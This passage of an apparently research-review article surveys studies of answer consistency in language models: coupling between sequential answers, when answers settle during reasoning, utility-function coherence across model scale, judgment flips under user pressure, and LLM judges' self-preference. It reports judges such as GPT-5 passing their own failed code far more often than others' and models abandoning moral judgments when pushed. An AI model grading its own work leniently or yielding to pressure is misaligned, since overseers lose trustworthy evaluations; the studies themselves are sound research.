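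At least in this model, much of the effect looks like contrast, which playing a survey respondent doesn't explain well. People who think a group is honest are more likely to think it trustworthy, so a good imitation of one person's answers would produce positive couplings for such pairs. Models with more evenly mixed signs, such as Gemma-2-9B with 56% positive couplings, could be responding sensibly to what the questions mean. Distinguishing contrast from a sensible response would require comparing each coupling with how people's answers to the same questions correlate.

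### Training and the system prompt can reverse the effect

Three of the 22 models were *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as chat assistants. Armstrong compared them with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. He also added a fixed push toward "Yes" along the shared direction and counted the questions for which the push made "yes" less likely. The last two columns show how often this happened.

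| Model | Positive couplings, base | Positive couplings, tuned | Questions pushed the opposite way, base | Questions pushed the opposite way, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 48% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 44% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74% | 12% | 0% | 96% |

The last two rows share a base model, so the difference between 14% and 96% must come from later training. Base models may favor positive couplings because they tend to continue patterns, so one "Yes" makes another more likely. It is unknown why instruction tuning weakens or reverses this. The comparison includes only three base models, and some of the figures for opposite pushes varied widely between groups of entities.

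In most models, the later question's response to the push predicted the coupling fairly well. The distance the earlier answer had moved the state along the direction predicted almost nothing. Whether an earlier "Yes" helps or hurts therefore depends mainly on the later question.

The system prompt can matter as much as training. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that it was a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of positive couplings rose from 12% to 81%. The ten heads that had carried the effect under the survey prompt worked in the opposite direction. Only one of the six models showed this reversal. The share rose from 44% to 62% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19% to about 30% in Llama-3.1-8B, and changed little in the other three.

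Kang's result for the job candidates came from this same Qwen model, so the 0.56 drop for candidate L might have been smaller, or even an increase, under a different system prompt.

These results fit in-context conditioning better than a general "drive" for consistency, which should make related answers agree whether the model is playing a survey respondent or an assistant. With in-context conditioning, an earlier answer leaves a trace whose effect depends on the next question, the training and the instructions. Training gives a model lasting habits in how it uses earlier answers, but the trace of any particular answer ends with the conversation.

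*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a related reversal in directions that separate factual from non-factual answers. After identifying these directions, the researchers replayed pre-written conversations, including one in which the model gradually took on the role of a god. The directions kept roughly the same meaning for general questions, but for questions about the subject of the conversation, factual answers moved to the non-factual side and vice versa. A direction labeled in one setting may therefore mean something else in another.

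### What inserted answers may distort

Armstrong inserted every first answer, and a model may process an inserted answer differently from one it generated. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When the experimenters also added a representation of "bread" to its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

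*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models make a similar comparison between a reply and what came before it. Models answered a question and then reported whether someone else had written the start of the answer. Their reports depended on whether the text matched a topic already represented at the user's tokens. The researchers could make a model report an insertion that had not happened, or miss a real one, by editing those representations.

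This matters for the coupling because the models were nearly certain of many answers, so either the "Yes" or the "No" was an answer the model would almost never have given. Part of the coupling could be a reaction to that unlikely answer. For questions where both answers are reasonably likely, researchers could avoid this problem by letting the model answer by itself and comparing the runs in which it said "yes" with those in which it said "no".

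The study also provides little direct evidence about moral judgment. The closest questions are about whether most members of a group are honest or care about the public good, and none is about whether an action is wrong. Every answer was a single word. Armstrong switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models that offer it, so they could not compare their answers before replying. Models that reason, or that give graded answers, could use earlier answers differently.

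### Settling on an answer before stating it

A model may have favored an answer for some time before generating it, which is not the case for an inserted answer. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure when that preference becomes stable. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose couplings reversed when the system prompt changed.

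The model had to work out whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a five-line template that ended with a verdict of "yes" or "no". At each token before the verdict, Zhang and colleagues calculated

δ = log P(a "yes" verdict) − log P(a "no" verdict),

using the probabilities that the model gave to writing each verdict at that point. They counted the answer as settled from the first token at which δ favored the eventual verdict by at least 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, and after which it never favored the other one.

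Generating the rest of the reply from each point would not have worked as a measure. Zhang and colleagues used temperature 0, so the continuation would always reach the same verdict, even if the model's probabilities were split almost evenly between verdicts at that point.

The preference settled an average of 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict in three versions of this task. In a separate task, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, it settled 31 tokens before the verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that the preference also settled before the verdict in other small models, and that the gap was shorter in a stricter replication.

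The leads in the even-number task are less surprising than they sound. The template requires the model to write the total, and then "even" or "odd", before the verdict, so for part of that time the answer was already in the text in different words. The comparison task is more interesting because the preference settled about five tokens into the reply, probably before the model had written out both sums. The model's verdict in this task was right 84% of the time, but wrong verdicts also settled early, so a stable preference does not indicate that the answer is correct.

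Zhang and colleagues could predict δ from the model's internal state with a correlation of about 0.95 when they fitted and tested their method on the same prompt format. When they fitted it on the other formats and tested it on a reworded prompt, the correlation fell to 0.38–0.44. Pushing the state along the directions they found moved δ by at most 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.58, and never changed the model's written verdict. Directions that predict a preference therefore don't necessarily control it.

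### Changes of mind during reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a model that reasons at length. The model had to move through a small maze drawn in text, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, the researchers forced it to choose left, right, up or down and recorded the probability of each move.

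Across 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. It typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, often hundreds of tokens before the text stated a conclusion. The probability of the model's final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

Okcu and colleagues located the halfway point by looking back from the end for the last change in the model's preferred move. Any sequence that changes and then stops has a last change, so finding one doesn't show that the model made its decision there. The preference became more stable over time, but even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was still a 9% chance of a later switch.

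In their most revealing test, they added one sentence to the reasoning text asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the model switched to the second choice every time. It still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. When they combined one maze position with reasoning written for another, the model usually chose the move that suited the reasoning, even though the correct map was in its context window.

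Editing the network directly did much less. Pushing the model's state toward a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push. Replacing the whole state over the last twelve tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% at best.

These results qualify the claim in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) that reasoning after a certain point has no influence on the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes answers that form before the written reasoning and are not affected by it. Further reasoning by the model may rarely change a settled answer, but a contrary sentence can still overturn it. An answer can therefore be stable without the model defending it, so early settling is not evidence of commitment in the strong sense.

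How readily the model followed the added sentence might depend on where the sentence appeared. Text in a model's reasoning normally reflects its own conclusions, so a sentence placed there may influence the model more than the same sentence from a user. Okcu and colleagues did not compare the two placements. A maze also has correct moves, unlike many moral dilemmas.

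## Tests of whether larger models have more coherent preferences

Another group of studies collects thousands of choices from a model and checks whether they are consistent with each other. Each choice comes from a fresh context window, so any consistency must come from the weights. These studies are therefore the main evidence on whether models have lasting preferences.

*Preference coherence* is the degree to which a model's choices are free of cycles, stable under reordering and describable by a single utility function. A *utility function* assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. One influential study concluded that coherence increases with model size, but several later studies dispute this.

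### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated utility functions for 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% decline in global poverty or an asteroid hitting Earth. In each prompt, they showed the model two outcomes, marked A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to reply with one letter. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the two outcomes and combined the answers from both orders.

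There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues began with a random selection of pairs and made a first estimate of the utilities. They then asked mainly about pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

The *Thurstonian model* they fitted treats an outcome's utility as something that varies from one choice to the next. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and its utility on a given occasion is a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

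P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

In an invented example, a kayak has a mean utility of 1.2 and a variance of 0.64, and a pet parrot has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.36. The means differ by 0.6 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the formula predicts that the language model will choose the kayak Φ(0.6) = 73% of the time. If it chose the kayak in 15 of 20 answers (75%), the prediction would be close. To fit the formula, researchers adjust all the means and variances until the predictions match the observed choices as well as possible, then check the fit on pairs they left out.

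If a language model usually chose the kayak over the parrot, the parrot over a horse and the horse over the kayak, no set of means for the three options could reproduce this *preference cycle*.

### The evidence that coherence grows with scale

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately in larger models. The open models ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, but the developers of the commercial ones, such as GPT-4o, have not published their sizes. Several comparisons instead order the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so "scale" in this study often means general ability.

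Preference cycles became much rarer as models got larger, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. The utilities also predicted some free responses, not just A/B choices. When asked which painting to save from a museum fire, for example, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

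*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6%, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 (93.4%), so the benefit of scale may level off once a model is moderately capable.

A good fit can reflect several different properties:

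| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | A model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z |
| Stability on repetition | The same prompt produces the same choice |
| Order invariance | The choice stays the same when X and Y swap places |
| Generalization to new cases | A model that prefers X to Y also prefers an improved X to Y |

A model can have one of these properties without another. For example, a model that always picks the first option gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated with the options in the same order, but its choices depend entirely on that order.

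### Transitivity

The drop in cycles is the strongest evidence that scale improves coherence. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found nearly perfect transitivity when twelve models chose between financial portfolios. Each portfolio had only an expected return and a measure of risk, so the portfolios were easier to rank consistently than the options in a moral dilemma.

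*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found significant violations of transitivity in all seven of the open-weight models it tested. The models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four subjects, including jokes and characters from the Moral Machine. For example, when gpt-oss-20b had to sacrifice someone, it tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues compared only answers to the same wording in the same order, so order effects can't fully explain them.

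Their statistical test is stricter than a search for cycles. It requires *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, X must beat Z at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. A Thurstonian model can fail this test if its outcomes have different variances. Suppose X, Y and Z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. X then beats Y 63% of the time and Y beats Z 92% of the time, but X beats Z only 74% of the time. This fails the test because 74% is below 92%, even though the ranking is clear and there is no cycle. The violations therefore don't by themselves rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which lets variances differ. The athlete example is a bigger problem for that model, because no choice of variances can produce a cycle in which each option usually beats the next.

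Chawla and colleagues suggest that models switch between several consistent rankings. If a model used the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY equally often, X would beat Y, Y would beat Z and Z would beat X, each two-thirds of the time. The researchers estimated how many rankings it took to describe each model's choices, and model size did not predict the number. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B's choices took one ranking to describe and Gemma 3 12B's took about two, but Qwen 3.6 35B's took more (2.85) than OLMo 3 7B's (2.43). For jokes, Gemma 4 31B's choices took about three.

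*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested transitivity in five models without reasoning, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model compared violations of seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty. The comparisons covered six levels of severity and two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons across the five models.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the models' more probable choices formed a single ranking. Coin flips would produce one in only about 0.24% of sets. When the researchers also required every choice to have a probability of at least 90%, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. A model could fail this stricter test just by rating two violations about equally bad.

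A mixture of rankings, the explanation that Chawla and colleagues favor, could account for only 13 of the 60 sets. This doesn't directly contradict their result, because they allowed for some random choices and looked for the description that predicted best, while the moral study required the probabilities to fit a mixture exactly. Still, switching between rankings is not yet a good general explanation.

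Very small models produce many more preference cycles than large ones, but the newer studies don't show that cycles keep decreasing as models get larger. None of these studies compares cycles in the same model with reasoning on and off, so the effect of reasoning is unknown.

### Stability on repetition

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 pairwise comparisons with one model and got the same winner in 98.6% of cases.

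Mazeika and colleagues ran a broader check on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, changing the wording and putting long software engineering tasks before the questions. The estimated utilities remained highly correlated across these variations, which suggests a fairly stable ranking, although some close choices could still have reversed.

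They also found that larger models favored one outcome more decisively. This could mean that larger models answer more consistently when a question is repeated, but the measure combines both presentation orders, so it can't separate that from consistency across orders. Reasoning might lead a model to the same conclusion more reliably, or differences in the sampled reasoning might lead to different answers. None of these studies isolates the effect of reasoning on repeated choices.

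### Order invariance

Averaging over both orders corrects for position bias but hides how much the individual choices depend on order. The table shows four invented models choosing between X and Y.

| Model's behavior | Chooses X when X is first | Chooses X when X is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans toward X in either order | 75% | 75% | 75% |
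| Leans toward X and toward the first option | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The Thurstonian fit uses only the last column, so the first two models appear equally indifferent, and the third and fourth look the same. A utility function can therefore fit the averages perfectly even when swapping the options often changes the choice.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge order effects and argue that models use them to express indifference. In both orders, GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, but when the choice was between the car and $3,000, it chose whichever option was labelled "A". In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Treating such answers as 50–50 preferences improved the fit across many models, which Mazeika and colleagues consider strong evidence for their interpretation.

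However, averaging would also improve the fit if position bias were simply an error, because the bias cancels out. A constant bias toward "A" would also explain the car example, since such biases mostly change close choices, as in Huang's dilemmas. The model could slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and still choose the money whenever it came first. Offering "no preference" as a third answer would help distinguish these explanations. A model that picks "A" to express indifference should switch to the third answer, while one that slightly prefers the car should not.

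Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern with portfolios. Moving an option could change how strongly a model favored it, but changed the model's choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping the order changed 8.5–8.8% of choices, while repeating the same prompt changed 1.4%. Yet scores calculated from the two orders correlated at 0.982. A model's overall ranking can thus be stable even when order changes a noticeable share of its individual choices.

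Position decides a much larger share of choices in some tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that it decided between 8% and 84% of choices between texts across runs, with a median of 40%.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, reversing the order changed the ranking, or which comparisons contradicted it, in 26 of 30 cases. This is a strict measure, since moving one principle by one place counts as a change. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with three of its six cases unchanged. In one of Grok's cases, violations of physical care went from worst to second-least bad, and most of the ranking reversed.

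Position bias alone could reverse a model's ranking. Suppose the prompts always print X before Y, Y before Z and X before Z. A model that always picks the first option will produce the ranking XYZ. If the prompts reverse every pair, it will produce ZYX. Transitive choices in a single order are therefore not enough to show that a model has a preference.

Averaging caused a different problem in the same study by making agreement between models look much stronger than it was in the choices being averaged. When the researchers averaged over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models had almost the same ranking, with violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Order is only partly responsible, because the averaging also combined different stories.

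Later work doesn't always deal with order effects. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a similar utility model and randomizes the order of each comparison, but notes that its error estimates do not correct for order effects.

Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rarer as models get larger, although even the most capable models they tested still had them in close comparisons. Later results, including Huang's, suggest that greater capability hasn't eliminated them. Reasoning may help, since it shrank the largest biases Huang found.

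### Generalization to new cases

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not predict choices about slightly different ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this using variations on outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three progressively worse and three progressively better versions, which formed a seven-step "ladder" with the original. For example, a ladder could run from a very deep recession to a mild one. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained.

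Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of each ladder with 30 unrelated statements, ten times in each order. If a model chooses a moderate recession over some other outcome, it should be at least as willing to choose a mild recession over that outcome. A ladder passes against a given statement if its share of wins never falls from one step to the next. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model received 3,000 pass-or-fail results.

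The table shows the pass rates of the six models tested both with and without reasoning. The last two columns give the share of ladder–statement combinations with a statistically clear trend across the seven steps.

| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
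| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The study's 16 configurations passed an average of 59.5% of the ladder tests. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the better step 99.0% of the time but passed only 41.3% of the ladder tests, so its failures are unlikely to come from confusion about which step is better.

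The pass rates make the inconsistency look more widespread than it is, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six moves up a ladder independently had a 92% chance of avoiding a dip, only about 60% of ladders would pass. The models did respond to the improvements, since a step's place on the ladder helped predict held-out choices for 95.1% of ladders. Order effects could also cause some dips, because a step that wins in both orders scores 100%, while the next step scores 50% if it wins only when printed first.

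Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't grow with scale. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle size did best with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B (60.0%) and the three-billion-parameter Ministral (58.2%) did better than the full GPT-5.4. These results are good evidence against a simple rule that more capable models generalize their preferences better, but they don't isolate the effect of size because the models also differ in training. Ajayi and colleagues note that companies often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, and suggest that this might make preferences more coherent.

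They also argue that reasoning matters more than scale. Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models. The gains were 17–33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family, enough for GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning to outperform the full GPT-5.4 without it, but they were small for Opus 4.6 and Nemotron. GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

Part of the gain may come from how the test scores flat results. If a model always chooses the other statement, every step scores 0%, and the ladder passes because the score never falls. That can be reasonable if the other statement is much more important, but it gives no evidence that the model's choices respond to the improvements. Reasoning made clear trends less common in all six models, as flatter results would. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate and the lowest share of clear trends. The test shows that reasoning often removes reversals,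 but it is weaker evidence that reasoning gives a model a more detailed set of preferences.

The GLM-4.5 base model has the lowest score, 10.1%, but this isn't quite comparable with the chat version's score. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model with exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counts as a failure. They scored the other models from 20 answers, where a tiny dip can appear as a tie.

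They also found lower pass rates for religion and personal freedom than for life and species. They suggest that the models are reproducing moral disagreements in their training data, but the evidence for that explanation is weak because these categories contain only one, three and four ladders.

### Resistance to pressure and misleading context

A model could have all four properties and still change its judgment when a user objects. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested this in 23 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. After a model judged a moral scenario, they tried to pressure or mislead it in five ways. Some added a false justification to the prompt or the image, and others forced the model to begin with the opposite answer or had a user repeatedly disagree with it. On average, 40.3% of judgments flipped.

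The effect of size depended on the model family. Under repeated disagreement, Qwen2.5-VL's average flip rate rose from 72% at 3 billion parameters to 88% at 32 billion, while InternVL3's fell from 51% at 2 billion to 14% at 38 billion. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither larger nor newer models are reliably more robust. Their test allowed up to five objections and counted a flip if the model changed its answer at any point, so the rates are higher than they would be for a single objection.

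Asking a model to review its answer restored only 37.6% of the flipped judgments on average, compared with 21.6% for a general instruction to follow its safety policies.

This result doesn't directly challenge Mazeika and colleagues, who did not claim that larger models resist pressure. Some of the false justifications also add claims that would matter if true, so a model that believed them could change its judgment without having inconsistent values. But a model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked neutral questions may still change its moral judgments in a conversation.

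### The missing tests of size and newer models

No published study seems to test all four properties in models released since July 2026. Huang and Zhang's experiment on user pressure included two such models but did not measure transitivity or generalization.

The effect of size would be clearest in models trained on the same data with the same methods. Researchers could test each model with and without reasoning, and report the choices for each order of the options before averaging them. They could also repeat the comparisons in one long conversation, with the earlier choices visible. Armstrong found that larger models use more attention heads to carry an earlier answer into the next one, but it is unknown whether this makes their later choices more consistent.

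## Studies of models judging their own outputs

Developers often use a language model to score or compare texts, which may include the model's own outputs. Most of the evidence falls short of showing that a model that favors its own outputs is standing by its earlier answers.

### Preference, recognition and attribution

*Self-preference* means that a judge favors its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. *Self-recognition* is a judge's ability to tell its own outputs from other texts. *Self-attribution bias* is a tendency to judge the same item more leniently when the prompt presents it as the judge's own.

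Self-preference is distinct from self-recognition, which is the ability to identify one's own text. A typical test of self-preference shows the judge two unlabeled texts in a fresh context window. The same model wrote one of them in another session, but nothing in the window indicates this. The judge may favor that text as a teacher who writes short sentences favors essays with short sentences, without knowing who wrote them. This isn't commitment to an earlier answer, because the judge has no record of having given one.

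Tests of self-attribution come closer to measuring commitment because they keep the text the same and change only its apparent author. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, credited Gemma's first answer to another model. Even in these tests, a lenient rating shows commitment in the strong sense only if the model also resists evidence against the work.

Unlike own-answer effects, self-preference lasts from one conversation to the next. It appears in fresh context windows, so it must come from the weights.

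### Recognition and preference rise together

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B as judges of news summaries. In the main test, a judge received one of its own summaries and one by a person or another model. It had to choose the better summary or, in a separate prompt, identify its own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

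The judges also tended to favor their own summaries. For each pair of models, the rates at which each judge chose its own summaries added up to more than 100%. If the two judges had agreed about quality, the total would have been exactly 100%, because each comparison had only one winner.

Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same linear trend.

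The researchers suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove this. Position bias may explain part of the link. Before training, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the two summaries swapped places, and a judge like that scores near 50% on both the recognition and preference tests once the orders are averaged. Training that makes a judge attend to the text would move both scores away from 50% together, but this doesn't explain why both moved toward the model's own summaries.

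### Familiar text

A rival explanation is that judges favor text to which they assign a high probability, whether or not they recognize it as their own. A language model gives its own typical phrasing a high probability, so its outputs have low perplexity by its own measure, and it would favor them as a judge. If so, it should favor text from another source just as much when that text is equally probable. *Self-Attribution Bias* credits this explanation to a 2024 paper by Wataoka and colleagues.

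Probability seems to influence judges only modestly in general. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which examined bias between languages rather than self-preference, found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between differences in perplexity and a judge's choices, which accounts for 9–16% of the variation.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested the role of style in self-preference by having another model rewrite the answers of two Llama models in one uniform style. They measured self-preference as the gap between how often a judge chose its own answers and how often a panel of other models chose them. The rewriting cut this gap from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the smaller Llama model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the larger one. The rewriting could have removed familiar phrasing or clues to authorship, so the result fits both accounts.

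### How hard questions imitate self-preference

Suppose a model judges its own answers against another model's on 100 questions. Its own answer is better on 55, but it picks its own on 60. The 5-point gap looks like self-preference.

Now suppose the judge picks its own answer on 42 of the 55 questions where that answer is better, and on 18 of the 45 where it is worse. It has made 13 mistakes against itself and 18 in its own favor, which produces the gap:

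0.45 × (18/45) − 0.55 × (13/55) = 0.18 − 0.13 = 0.05.

The 18 mistakes could come from the difficulty of the questions rather than favoritism. The judge's own answers to those 45 questions were the worse ones, so the questions are probably hard for it, and a model that can't solve a problem may also struggle to tell which of two solutions is right. It judged 40% of these comparisons wrongly and 24% of the others. If its error rate had been the same on both, it would have picked its own answer slightly less than 55% of the time.

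A control for difficulty keeps the 45 questions and the rival's answers, but replaces the judge's answers with equally bad ones from other models. If the judge picks 18 of the replacements, as many as it picked of its own answers, its mistakes give no evidence of self-preference. If it picks 16, the excess for its own answers is 2 of 45, or 4.4 points, and difficulty accounts for the other 16 mistakes. The original gap of 5 points is consistent with either result.

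### What remains after a control for difficulty

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, they found other models' answers that were also worse than the reference. They then calculated

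Δ = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer),

with the same reference answer as the opponent both times. Their conclusion was that a judge's uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. In 44% of the experiments, the control left no self-preference or a negative value.

The table shows how much the results varied. The last column is the average Δ.

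| Judge | Task | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Helpful answers | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Helpful answers | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Truthful answers | 28.9% | 12.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
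| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The control reversed an earlier conclusion about model size. Chen and colleagues had found a gap of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, and concluded that larger models are less biased. But the smallest model chose almost at random between its own worse answers and the reference. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time, which looks like a large bias if that answer is nearly always worse. With the control, the smallest model showed no self-preference, while the 14-billion-parameter version had an excess of 9.2 points.

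The 89.6% reduction is measured from a high baseline. Before the control, every vote for the judge's own worse answer counts as self-preference, so a judge choosing at random would score 50%. The figure also appears to be a simple average of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the news summaries. In 16 of them the reduction exceeds 100%, because the judge favored other models' bad answers over its own. Counting those as 100% would lower the average to about 85%. Difficulty would still explain most of the measured effect on average, but some of the stronger judges show sizable self-preference even after the control.

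GPT-4's negative result casts doubt on the early finding because both come from the same summarization task. However, the replacement summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Roytburg and colleagues checked that the original and replacement summaries both lost to the same reference, but one could still have been worse than the other.

A judge might also repeat the mistake it made when answering. If it misreads a problem, it will approve any answer based on the same misreading, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this by using only replacements with the same wrong answer. Across mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, but Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Shared mistakes may therefore explain some of what remains, but not all of it.

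### Self-preference with objective criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave twelve judges the narrower task of deciding whether an output met each criterion in a list, called a rubric. For example, a criterion might require that a text contain no commas or that a program pass a particular test. Software can check these criteria, so the correct verdict is known.

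The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The raw figures in the table above do not include this comparison.

On programming tasks, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38%), about 20 times the average of 1.9% for unrelated models' failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 1.8 times as high for its own failures as for unrelated models'. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than unrelated models' failures, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

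A strong model's bugs may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and in the easiest group GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, was 6.0 overall but 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, neither distinguishable from 1. They also checked 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, and GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude's.

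A test of the familiarity account compared outputs with similar perplexity, using the nine judges with open weights. Among the quarter of outputs to which each judge assigned the highest probability, the ratio was 1.48 for programming and 0.94 for instructions, and the second figure is not distinguishable from 1. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference in programming. The control is rough, though, because a judge's own outputs could still be the most probable within that quarter.

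Recognition made a clearer difference. When judges correctly identified a program as their own, the ratio was 1.88, compared with 0.72 when they did not. For instructions, the figures were 1.16 and 1.09. This supports the early finding that links recognition to preference, but the causation could be reversed, since a judge might claim a program because it considers the program correct. Examining other models' programs that a judge mistook for its own would help, because any leniency toward them could not come from the judge having written them.

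The two studies conflict less than they seem to from their headline figures. Both find that difficulty can inflate self-preference and that some strong judges still show it after a control. They also use different units. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 1.8 comes from false-pass rates of 29.7% and 16.6%. That difference of 13 points is within the range of the larger excesses that Roytburg and colleagues found, while GPT-5's difference of 36 points is well above it. Roytburg and colleagues tested older models, so their average is a poor guide to newer judges.

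Reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. Qwen2.5-14B's excess on mathematics rose from −2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning to 18.4 with it. Pombal and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not reduce their self-preference on instructions.

### The same work under a different label

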